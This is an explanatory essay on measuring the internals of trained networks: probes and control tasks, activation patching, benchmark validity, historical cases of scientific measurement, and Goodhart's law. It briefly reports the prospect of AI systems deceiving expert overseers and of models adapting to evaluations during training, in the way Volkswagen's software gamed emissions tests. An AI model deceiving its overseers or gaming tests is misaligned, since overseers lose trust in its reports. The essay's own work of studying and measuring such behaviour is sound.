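# Measuring the internals of trained models to test scientific hypotheses

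## Measuring a trained model instead of ranking it

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Researchers measure the internals of a trained network to test a hypothesis that implies what some quantity should be. They may take that quantity from the network's parameters, from the numbers it computes on the way to an output, or from the record of its training. This work overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behavior. It is broader, because many of the hypotheses concern why training succeeds at all or why a trained network performs well on data it wasn't trained on.

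Most published numbers about machine-learning models are used mainly to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark score is one model's result. Suppose that one language model solves 80% of a set of addition problems and another solves 84%. The second is better at that set, but the scores don't show whether either model carries digits from column to column or has largely memorized the sums from its training text. A third model that solves 90% would not settle that question. To find out how a model works, a researcher has to identify what should differ, inside the model or in its pattern of errors, depending on which explanation is true, and then check for that difference.

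### What counts as a measurement

*Measuring and forecasting risks*, a 2021 call for research proposals that Jacob Steinhardt wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines a measurement as "any reproducible quantity or set of quantities" associated with a phenomenon of interest. The definition covers accuracy on a benchmark, probing accuracy (how well a small classifier can read a property off a network's internals), and disagreement rates, such as how often two models trained in the same way answer the same question differently. A measurement can also be a whole curve, such as accuracy plotted against model size, or a subjective judgement, if enough human raters make it under the same instructions.

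The definition excludes single anecdotes, thought experiments, theorems and methods for improving performance. Theorems often supply the predictions that measurements test. But a theorem holds for a mathematical object under stated assumptions, and finding out whether a given trained network meets them requires examining the network.

Steinhardt wanted more of this work mainly because researchers had not yet operationalised many of the most important risks from machine learning, meaning that nobody had said which observable quantity would rise with the risk. Once such a quantity exists, people can hold models to a standard and compare different developers' systems, and developers have a reason to spend money on improving it. He also cared about forecasting, and ranked kinds of knowledge about a phenomenon by how much they help with it. From least to most helpful, these are an example alone,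 a systematic description, knowledge of whether the phenomenon grows or shrinks as models and datasets get larger, and a numerical law for how fast it does so.

Some of the risks in question cannot be measured directly because they do not exist yet. For example, nobody can measure how a system deceives expert overseers until there is a system able to do it. The call proposed studying a weaker version of the problem. Researchers would train a model under hurried, poorly paid supervisors, have careful ones check the results, and record how much more careful the supervision must become as the model improves. This seems reasonable, though it assumes that the relation found with weak supervisors also holds for strong ones.

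The definition doesn't require looking inside the model, and a good deal of useful measurement is purely behavioural. The case for looking inside rests partly on an analogy with biology. Watching an organism's behaviour gives only partial insight into it, and Steinhardt thinks the same is true of watching a network's outputs. *The Science of Measurement in Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk by Steinhardt, picks out three quantities beyond test accuracy: how much results vary from one data point to the next, how similar the internal representations of two networks are, and how robust a model is. Steinhardt also says that these richer quantities are harder to measure correctly. There are many competing formulas for similarity, and statistical noise often swamps both similarity and variation. The 2021 call therefore required applicants to identify the sources of noise, show that the quantity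 responds to the thing they named it after, build baselines and controls, and say whether their results agreed with other measures of the same phenomenon.

### What there is inside a network to measure

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and after training they stay the same whatever text it receives. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In a typical language model, each word or fragment of a word has its own list of several thousand activations at each of several dozen layers, and each layer computes its lists from those of the previous layer. Training also produces a gradient at every step, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error fastest, and researchers can save copies of the weights along the way.

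A single activation rarely has a meaning that a person could name. Researchers instead look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in its activations. If plural nouns shift the activations one way and singular nouns shift them another, the line between the two is a candidate direction for grammatical number, and a word's position along that line measures how strongly the network represents it as plural. A network can represent more features than it has activations per layer because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these directions interfere little as long as only a few are in use at once.

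That packing is the reason for the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Call one list of activations x. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f, which is zero or positive, says how strongly that direction is present. The number n may be many times the length of x. In the basic version, training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f values. The first term alone would let the autoencoder use every direction a little. The penalty pushes most of the f values to zero, so that any one input uses perhaps a few dozen directions out of tens of thousands.

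A researcher has to assign a meaning to each direction, because that procedure doesn't supply one. The researcher looks at the inputs for which a given f is largest and, if they are mostly legal contracts, for example, labels the direction "legal language." The label is a hypothesis about the feature and needs testing.

### Observing, decoding and intervening

There are three ways of getting a number out of a network, and they support different conclusions.

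The simplest method is to observe a quantity as it stands, such as the overall size of the weights, the curvature of the training error around them, or the share of features active on a typical input. Observation requires few assumptions and often suits questions about training, where a theory may imply that some quantity should shrink or stay constant and the researcher only has to plot it.

Decoding tests whether a property of the input can be predicted from the model's activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs whose property is known, trains a small classifier (a probe) on some of them, and tests it on the rest. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts that the property is present if the sum exceeds a threshold. A good score shows that a probe of that kind can extract the information from the activations, but it does not show that the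 network uses it.

Testing whether a model uses an internal quantity requires changing that quantity and recording what happens to the output. An ablation removes a component or sets it to a neutral value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. The average is often safer, because the component may never take the value zero in normal operation, and the damage might then come from giving later layers unusual input. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Roughly, ablation tests whether the component is necessary for the output, and patching can test whether the component's contents are enough to restore a particular output.

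A researcher can use a sparse autoencoder in all three roles, by counting how often a feature is active, using its strength to detect a property, or switching it off and observing how the output changes. Reports that mention "finding a feature" do not always make clear which of these was done, and the value of the finding depends heavily on which it was.

### How a measurement tests a hypothesis

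In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that proper measurement must start from a theory about what causes what. Their example is the fragility of a glass. To measure it, one first supposes that the force of a blow determines whether the glass breaks, then varies the force to find the breaking point. The average survival rate over some collection of accidents would be a poor substitute. A capability such as arithmetic should be measured the same way. The researcher guesses which features of a problem make it hard, such as the number of digits or steps, varies them one at a time, and measures how the probability of a correct answer changes. A benchmark average instead mixes the sources of difficulty into one figure.

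Their programme is behavioural, and they say explicitly that it can proceed without any knowledge of mechanism. Behavioural results are enough for many practical purposes. For example, an engineer who knows at how many digits a model starts to fail may not care why. Internal measurement is most useful when two mechanisms would produce the same behaviour in every condition we can test, or when the claim is about the mechanism itself.

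Suppose the hypothesis is that some middle layer of a language model represents the part of speech that each word has in its sentence. The hypothesis predicts that a probe trained on the layer's activations will identify the part of speech of words in new sentences with high accuracy. However, the activations may carry only the identity of each word, and the probe may have memorised a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe could associate with the label "verb". Either explanation would lead to high accuracy on ordinary text, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish between them. The researcher also needs a control, which is the same measurement made where the hypothesised property is absent.

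Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, supplied one. Give every word in the vocabulary a part of speech picked at random, so that "walk" might become a preposition and "table" an adverb. Then relabel the whole corpus accordingly, each word keeping its random label wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe again. No grammar connects these labels to the sentences. A probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label, so its score shows how far memorising can go. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

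selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random control labels

Suppose the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 85% on the control labels, so its selectivity is 7 points. The 92% then looks like weak support for the hypothesis, because a probe of this kind can reach 85% on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. Reporting the 92% without the control would make the support look strong. If the control score were 30%, the same 92% would be far more impressive. Low selectivity doesn't refute the hypothesis either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets it as leaving open whether the probe relied on the property or on something incidental. This seems right, since the layer may represent part of speech well even if this probe is a bad way to show it.

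A simpler probe is often the remedy. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which can only weigh and add activations, were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy. On a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on which others, the probes with hidden layers were more accurate. Redesigning these larger probes made them more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off parts of the probe at random during training, was the most popular way to restrain them, but it often did not make them more selective.

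### Arguments over the control

Random labels are a crude control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects to this one because it gives each word a single fixed label, whereas a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unseen words, so the task has little in common with natural language. This affects how to read the 7 points above. A word list must get "love" wrong some of the time on the real labels but never has to on the random ones, so the control may make the rival account look somewhat stronger than it is.

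*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model by prompting it instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. On random part-of-speech labels the method scored 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison. An earlier test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that the representations can't help predict random labels and any success must therefore come from the probe. But a language model's activations normally encode which word they belong to, and that is the only information needed to learn a random label for each word.

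*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that reaches high accuracy only by learning a long list scores badly, because the number of bits also reflects the effort of learning. According to the paper, the method needs none of the tuning that selectivity requires.

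The other response keeps Hewitt and Liang's idea but designs the control around a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The first control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. The second shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that position doesn't help tell them apart. Against the second control, all 50 of the main probes kept a positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured in area under the ROC curve,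 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. These margins are more informative than a comparison with random word labels would have been, because the paper identifies a rival explanation and measures how much of the probes' performance it doesn't account for.

### Patching, worked through

This example of patching again uses invented numbers. In the clean run, a language model receives "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. In the corrupted run, the prompt has "Italy" in place of "France", and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.1. The hypothesis is that the activations at the country's name, in a certain layer, carry the information about which country it is. To test this, the researcher repeats the corrupted run, replacing only those activations with the ones saved from the clean run, and lets the model finish. The probability of "Paris" rises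 to 0.7.

The corruption lowered the probability by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the patch raised it by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the patch restored 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%, of the lost probability. If the hypothesis had been wrong and those activations were irrelevant, the probability should have stayed near 0.1.

Patching, like probing, needs a control. Any disturbance at that spot might make the model more likely to say "Paris", a common word in text about capitals. Copying in the activations from a prompt about Spain would test that, since the hypothesis predicts that "Madrid" would then become more likely and "Paris" would not. Patching the same layer at a different word tests whether the location matters.

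The same information passes through successive layers, so the 75% is not the share of the fact that this layer contains. The layer before it might restore 60% and the one after it 80%, and the percentages need not add up to 100%. They also depend on the scale: if the researcher uses the logarithm of the odds, as many do, the same three probabilities give a restoration of about 69%. Neither figure is the true one, and comparisons between layers or models make sense only when the same scale is used throughout.

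### What benchmarks establish

Benchmarks are still useful, and the best defence of them also rests on measurement. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, grants most of the familiar complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and transfer badly to the real world, but points out that they worked anyway. For most of a decade, image-recognition research depended on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. When researchers later checked, models ranked in largely the same order on both. They also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same again. The accuracies did not carry over, even between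 similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the rankings rather than the scores.

Hardt doubts that this stability survives in language models. Their developers train them on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know how much of the tested material each model has seen, and a weaker model may score higher because it saw more. Training every model on the same task-specific data before the test can correct for this. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into a single ranking, which has the same problems as adding up votes. For example, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. As models become better than the people who grade them, developers use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own output. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction helps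 no more than collecting twice as many human labels would.

Even a perfectly stable ranking may not rank models by what the benchmark is named after. This is the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where intelligence and personality also cannot be observed directly. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so some of the reported differences between models may be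 due to chance. One of the review's examples is a benchmark that uses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The numbers in those questions are chosen to be easy to handle, so success on them would not predict success with the larger numbers on which language models struggle.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmark scores, whereas the review examined benchmark design. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after discarding those with saturated scores or formatting faults. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that those sharing a label such as "bias" or "refusal" frequently disagreed.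 Sharing a scoring method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did (standardised effects of 0.275 and 0.138). The accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. This is not surprising, because the right answer to many of its questions is "not answerable", and a model can miss that through either prejudice or bad reasoning.

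These results are more consistent with Hardt's than they first appear. If models keep the same order on almost any test of capability, that consistency helps people choose a model but makes it harder to learn about reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may influence scores on many benchmarks at once, so a finer difference between reasoning and knowledge could still be hidden. They also do not treat disagreement among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks were badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts that do not vary together. The results did support some labels, since tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of refusing harmless ones ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers would have hoped.

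Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A, which they write as M ∧ A → I. Inferring that a model will do about as well on new data of the same kind requires statistical assumptions, namely that the test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from a single source, and plentiful. Broader claims, such as those about image classification or reasoning in general, need further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state these, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

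The same rule applies to internal measurements. In the invented probing example, M is the accuracy of 92% and I is the claim that the layer represents part of speech. A includes the assumption that a memorised word list could not have done nearly as well, but the control's accuracy of 85% casts doubt on that assumption.

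## What measurement has done in science and public policy

Steinhardt's confidence in measurement comes partly from history. In an Imbue podcast interview, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he said that *The Eighth Day of Creation*, a history of molecular biology from the 1940s to the 1970s, got him thinking about measurement, and he cited X-ray crystallography as a technique that changed its field. In a 2026 essay on AI governance, he argued that regulators can't regulate what they can't measure, and that better instruments have repeatedly made good policy possible in climate, food safety and the COVID-19 pandemic. Jack Clark agreed with the general thesis in his newsletter *Import AI 446* (February 2026). Clark has built measurement teams at the AI company Anthropic, which gives him both experience with the subject and a stake in it.

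In these histories, some measurements let people decide between rival explanations, some alerted them to a trend, and some made a rule enforceable. Researchers measure a network's internals to decide between explanations, so the histories of DNA and the thermometer are more relevant to their work than the history of regulation.

### X-ray images of DNA

By 1950 chemists knew that DNA consists of chains of nucleotides, each with a sugar, a phosphate group and one of four bases. They did not know how many chains a molecule has, whether the bases point inward or outward, or how the molecule folds. To find out, crystallographers shone X-rays through a fibre in which many DNA molecules lay side by side. The atoms scatter the rays, which reinforce one another only in certain directions and leave spots on a photographic plate. Larger repeating distances in the molecule produce more closely spaced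 spots.

The plate records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase (the point its wave has reached in its cycle), and calculating the atoms' positions requires both. Researchers could calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce and compare it with the photograph, but they could not calculate the structure directly from the photograph. Bolinska (2018), in *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination*, therefore treats each photograph as a constraint that eliminates some candidate structures.

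Early X-ray photographs of DNA were misleading. William Astbury published one in 1947 that researchers thought showed a structure repeating every 27 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Rosalind Franklin, at King's College London, discovered that DNA has a drier A form and a wetter B form, and that Astbury's sample had contained both. She and Raymond Gosling controlled the humidity so they could photograph each form separately. Their best picture of the B form, Photo 51, shows dark spots in the shape of an X.

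Franklin and Gosling (1953), in *Molecular Configuration in Sodium Thymonucleate*, showed that an equation for scattering from a helix predicts the X-shaped pattern in the photograph. From the photograph they calculated a radius of 10 ångströms and ten nucleotides per turn. Phosphorus scatters X-rays more strongly than the other atoms in DNA because it has more electrons, so they attributed the strongest spots to it and concluded that the phosphates lie on the outside. Their evidence for two chains was less direct because it came from the A form. They argued that a reversible change between the forms was unlikely to alter the number of chains. They also said that the X-ray data alone could not prove the molecule was a helix.

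These results counted against non-helical structures and against Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's model of three chains with the phosphates near the centre. Watson and Crick (1953), in *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*, rejected the same model on chemical grounds, because its tightly packed, negatively charged phosphates would repel one another and some of its atoms seemed too close. Their own model had two chains with the bases paired on the inside. Each nucleotide sits 3.4 ångströms along from the last and turns by 36°, so the helix completes a turn every 10 nucleotides, or 34 ångströms. The model pairs adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine, which explained why chemical measurements had found nearly equal amounts of the two bases in each pair. Watson and Crick still said the structure would remain "unproved" until someone had checked it against more exact data.

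How much credit the photographs deserve is disputed. Bolinska argues that the structure came mainly from building models out of known bond lengths and angles, and that this was the better strategy because researchers could be surer of those than of their reading of a photograph. As an example of how such a reading could mislead, she describes how Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz compared twenty structures for keratin, the protein in hair and wool, in 1950. They chose the one that best explained a single prominent spot, and discarded a structure fairly similar to the correct one, which Pauling later found.

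However, Watson and Crick relied on the King's College data more than they admitted in their paper. Maurice Wilkins had shown Watson one of Franklin's photographs without her permission. Crick had also seen a report that, according to *The DNA Story, Part III*, included her finding about the phosphates and the crystal symmetry of the A form. He later said the report led him to conclude that the two chains run in opposite directions. Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort argued in a 2023 reassessment that Franklin was an equal contributor, according to the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin's contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted*.

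A good image alone was not enough to reveal the structure of DNA. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* reports that E. Beighton, in Astbury's laboratory, recorded a clear helical cross in 1951, almost a year before Photo 51, but this did not lead to the double helix. The fibre data also could not show how DNA's shape varies from one base pair to the next, because, as *Beyond the double helix* points out, the patterns averaged over all the sequences in the sample.

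### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Franklin had an equation for how helices scatter X-rays, but the people who developed the thermometer had nothing comparable. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, is about this problem. People can't observe temperature X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, such as the height Y of a liquid in a tube, using a rule X = f(Y). But to check the rule, they would already need to know X, which requires a thermometer they can trust.

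Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* give readings for three thermometers that all show 0 °C in freezing water and 100 °C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, the alcohol one reads 44 °C and the one filled with water reads 26 °C.

Even the fixed points of the thermometer scale were hard to establish. When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The solution was to put the thermometer in the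 steam, whose temperature is much steadier. According to NYU, Henry Cavendish recommended doing this in a closed vessel.

De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. On his scale, where water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should have read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the best. But his calculation assumed that a given amount of heat warms water by the same number of degrees whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. Neither could prove his case without a thermometer that both sides trusted.

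In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress by asking for less. He tested whether thermometers of one type agree with each other when their construction varies in ways that should not matter. For mercury he varied the glass and compared the readings with those of an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of the air inside it:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
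|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of this range, the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled to different densities, and their readings never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees up to 340 °C. The test needs almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that an object has one temperature at a time. If two thermometers give different readings in the same situation, they can't both be right.

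Passing the test does not prove that a thermometer is right. Near 320 °C, a thermometer containing a different gas read almost 3 degrees below the air thermometer. If several types had each passed the test but disagreed with one another, it could not have shown which was right. Regnault also used a mercury thermometer inside his air apparatus to correct for the small amount of air in its connecting tubes, though the error this could cause was small. His results did not cover the heat of a furnace, which Josiah Wedgwood had measured by the shrinkage of clay. According to NYU, the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred were each as poorly established as his own, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

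Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then correct the first with it. The thermometer may not be typical, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes Thomas Kuhn's view that physical scientists usually accept a theory long before they can test it with numbers, and then judge new methods by whether they agree with the theory. For example, Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their methods by assuming the law was true.

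Someone who invents a new quantity for neural networks is usually closer to Regnault's position than to Franklin's, because no established theory predicts what its value should be. They can still apply Regnault's test by measuring two networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a measure of a supposedly general property gives very different values for the two, either the measure is unreliable or the property is less general than its name suggests.

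### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

In the mid-1950s nobody knew whether carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil was building up in the air. Many scientists expected the oceans to absorb nearly all of it, and existing measurements varied too much to settle the question. In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, began continuous measurements at an observatory about 3,400 metres up Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from large sources of the gas. His instrument passed infrared light through a sample of air and measured how much was lost, which indicates the amount of carbon dioxide because the gas absorbs some of that light. He calibrated the instrument with gases of known composition.

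The resulting graph, the Keeling curve, rises and falls by about 6 parts per million each year, mainly because northern plants take up the gas in summer. The yearly average climbed from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to 424.6 in 2024, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The rise settled the question about the oceans, since roughly half of what people emit stays in the air. The curve alone did not establish that the extra gas came from fossil fuels, which researchers inferred partly from its carbon isotopes, or how much warming would follow.

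The Keeling curve both tested a hypothesis and alerted people to a trend. Steinhardt describes such monitoring as the foundation of modern climate policy, and said in the interview that it helped people recognise later heat waves and fires as part of a pattern. That seems right about people's understanding, but they were slow to act on it. Governments did not agree on a climate treaty until 1992, and the carbon dioxide concentration went from rising by less than 1 part per million a year in the 1960s to more than 2 a year in the 2010s.

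For AI, Steinhardt's example of a measurement that guides strategy is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete on its own. He cites a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, whereas METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Wedgwood faced a similar problem when the quantity he was measuring rose beyond the range of the instrument.

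### Methane leaks seen from orbit

Methane is invisible, and oil and gas operators long estimated their leaks from standard tables instead of measuring them. Some satellites can now detect large leaks. Sunlight reflected from the ground passes through the air on its way to the satellite, and methane absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so the missing light gives the amount of methane above each patch of ground. One common way to turn a picture of a plume into a leak rate is

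leak rate = wind speed × excess methane in the plume / length of the plume

In an invented example, a plume 2,000 metres long holds 500 kilograms of excess methane and the wind blows at 4 metres per second. The leak rate is 4 × 500 / 2,000 = 1 kilogram per second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour. If the true wind speed is 30% higher, the leak rate is also 30% higher.

Operators have repaired major methane leaks within days of detection at some sites, but this is not the norm that Steinhardt describes. The UN Environment Programme, which alerts governments and companies to large plumes, reported in 2024 that about 1% of some 1,200 alerts had received a substantive response. In 2025 it reported that the share had risen to about 12%. The EU's 2024 methane regulation requires importers of fossil fuels to show that producers abroad monitor and report their emissions in a way equivalent to the EU's own rules,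 and it uses satellites for a separate monitoring and alert system. These requirements are less specific than the satellite-verified import standards that Steinhardt says the EU adopted because of satellite imaging.

### The fuel-economy test

A chassis dynamometer is a set of rollers on which a car can drive in place. Engineers first let the car coast on a track and record how quickly it slows down, which gives the force of air and tyre resistance at each speed. The rollers then apply that force while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds, and the laboratory calculates the fuel used from the carbon in the exhaust. Because the route, weather and traffic are the same every time, two laboratories testing the same model can expect similar results.

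Steinhardt credits this machine with making possible the US standards for the average fuel economy of each manufacturer's cars, known as CAFE. The law that created the standards, which Congress passed in 1975 after the oil embargo, supports him. It required the Environmental Protection Agency to test passenger cars with the procedures it had used for the 1975 model year, or with ones that gave comparable results, and to weight city driving at 55% and highway driving at 45%. A car that gets 20 miles per gallon in the city test and 30 in the highway test scores 1 / (0.55/20 + 0.45/30), or about 23.5. The standard for passenger cars was 18 miles per gallon in 1978 and 27.5 in 1985.

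Such a test makes it possible to enforce a rule, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero, although the test worked as well as before.

Steinhardt's claim about carbon markets is less well supported. He says cap-and-trade, in which firms buy and sell permits to emit, required continuous measurement of industrial carbon dioxide. This is nearly true of the US sulphur dioxide market, whose founding law required monitors in power-plant chimneys. But most plants in the EU's carbon market calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn.

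### What the policy cases support

The methane images and the fuel-economy test made known quantities easy to check and hard to deny. Physicists already knew which wavelengths methane absorbs, and nobody disputed what a gallon of petrol was, so neither measurement decided between theories. These examples support Steinhardt's argument that auditors and regulators of AI need agreed measurements, but they give little support to the idea that measuring a network's internals will show how it works. Only the Keeling curve supports both claims, and it owed much of its authority to the fact that scientists already understood in outline how emissions cause warming. Steinhardt acknowledges that it is less obvious what to measure in AI.

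Measurement is only part of his argument. Four of the ten historical examples in his essay, including vaccines and pasteurisation, worked by making a safer or cleaner option cheap enough to become normal.

### Objections and replies

Steinhardt chose successes, and neither he nor Clark counts the instruments that misled people or led nowhere, so their examples cannot show that measurement usually pays off. The histories Steinhardt draws on contain several such cases, including the keratin spot, the Leeds photograph of 1951 and most of the methane alerts, and brain imaging has also produced false positives. The record does show that measurement can settle questions that argument has failed to settle. It also gives some idea of when this happens, because the measurements that worked best tested a definite rival hypothesis or agreed with a second method.

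Another objection is that people game a measure once it matters to them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. A central bank may find that the money supply predicts inflation and start to control the money supply. Lenders then move to kinds of credit that the statistic leaves out, and the prediction fails. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

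Volkswagen optimised its diesel cars for the official emissions test by writing software that detected when a car was being tested on a dynamometer and reduced the pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the difference between test and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

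Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI makes the problem worse. A carmaker needs engineers to study a test and design a way round it, whereas an AI model can adapt to an evaluation during training without anyone intending it. Benchmark questions have also leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. They conclude that every such measure becomes less reliable under enough pressure, and that better tests only delay this. They recommend that regulators use several measures that constrain each other, let each evaluation framework expire unless someone revalidates it, and study how measures fail.

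These precautions are sensible, but the claim that decay is inevitable seems too strong. The fuel-economy test has been under commercial pressure since the 1970s and still ranks cars usefully. The danger also depends on whether anyone optimises for the number. A quantity inside a network is relatively safe while researchers only observe it. If a developer trains models to improve it, or keeps only the models that score well on it, Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to a benchmark.

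A precise measurement can still measure the wrong thing. Drivers found that they got fewer miles per gallon than the dynamometer results, so from the 1985 model year the Environmental Protection Agency reduced the figures on new cars' window stickers by 10% for city driving and 22% for highway driving. The fuel-economy standards kept the unadjusted figures, which were repeatable but too high. The maker of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror ground it very precisely to the wrong shape, with an error of just over two microns, because the instrument used to check it was out of adjustment. Gasser and colleagues note that there was no effective independent cross-check. Repeating the test with the same instrument would not have revealed the error, which was the same each time.

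An independent instrument can catch a mistake like the one in Hubble's mirror because a mirror has one shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that poverty and the quality of a doctoral programme, for example, may not have a single value. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that such concepts have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing some of their meaning, and that researchers need several measures, chosen for the purpose at hand. "Honesty" in a language model may well be a concept of this kind. The average size of a network's weights does have a single value, so two laboratories that measure it in the same network should get the same answer, though they can still disagree about what it implies.

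## Why training works: batch normalisation and the curvature of the loss

Measurements inside networks have counted against two ideas about why training works that most researchers accepted in the 2010s. The first is that batch normalisation, a popular technique for speeding up training, works by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. The second concerns the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on the training data and that each training step is meant to reduce. Following textbook optimisation theory, researchers assumed that training stays in places where the loss is not too sharply curved for the size of the steps.

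### What batch normalisation does

At each training step a network usually processes a mini-batch, a small random group of training examples. Batch normalisation takes the values of one activation across the mini-batch and rescales them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For an activation x, the calculation is

x̂ = (x − mean) / √variance

y = γx̂ + β

and the next part of the network receives y. (In practice a tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.) If the activation is 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples, its mean and variance are both 5, and the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the normalisation where that helps. With γ = √5 and β = 5, the original four values come back. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance, so that its output for one example doesn't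 depend on the others in the batch.

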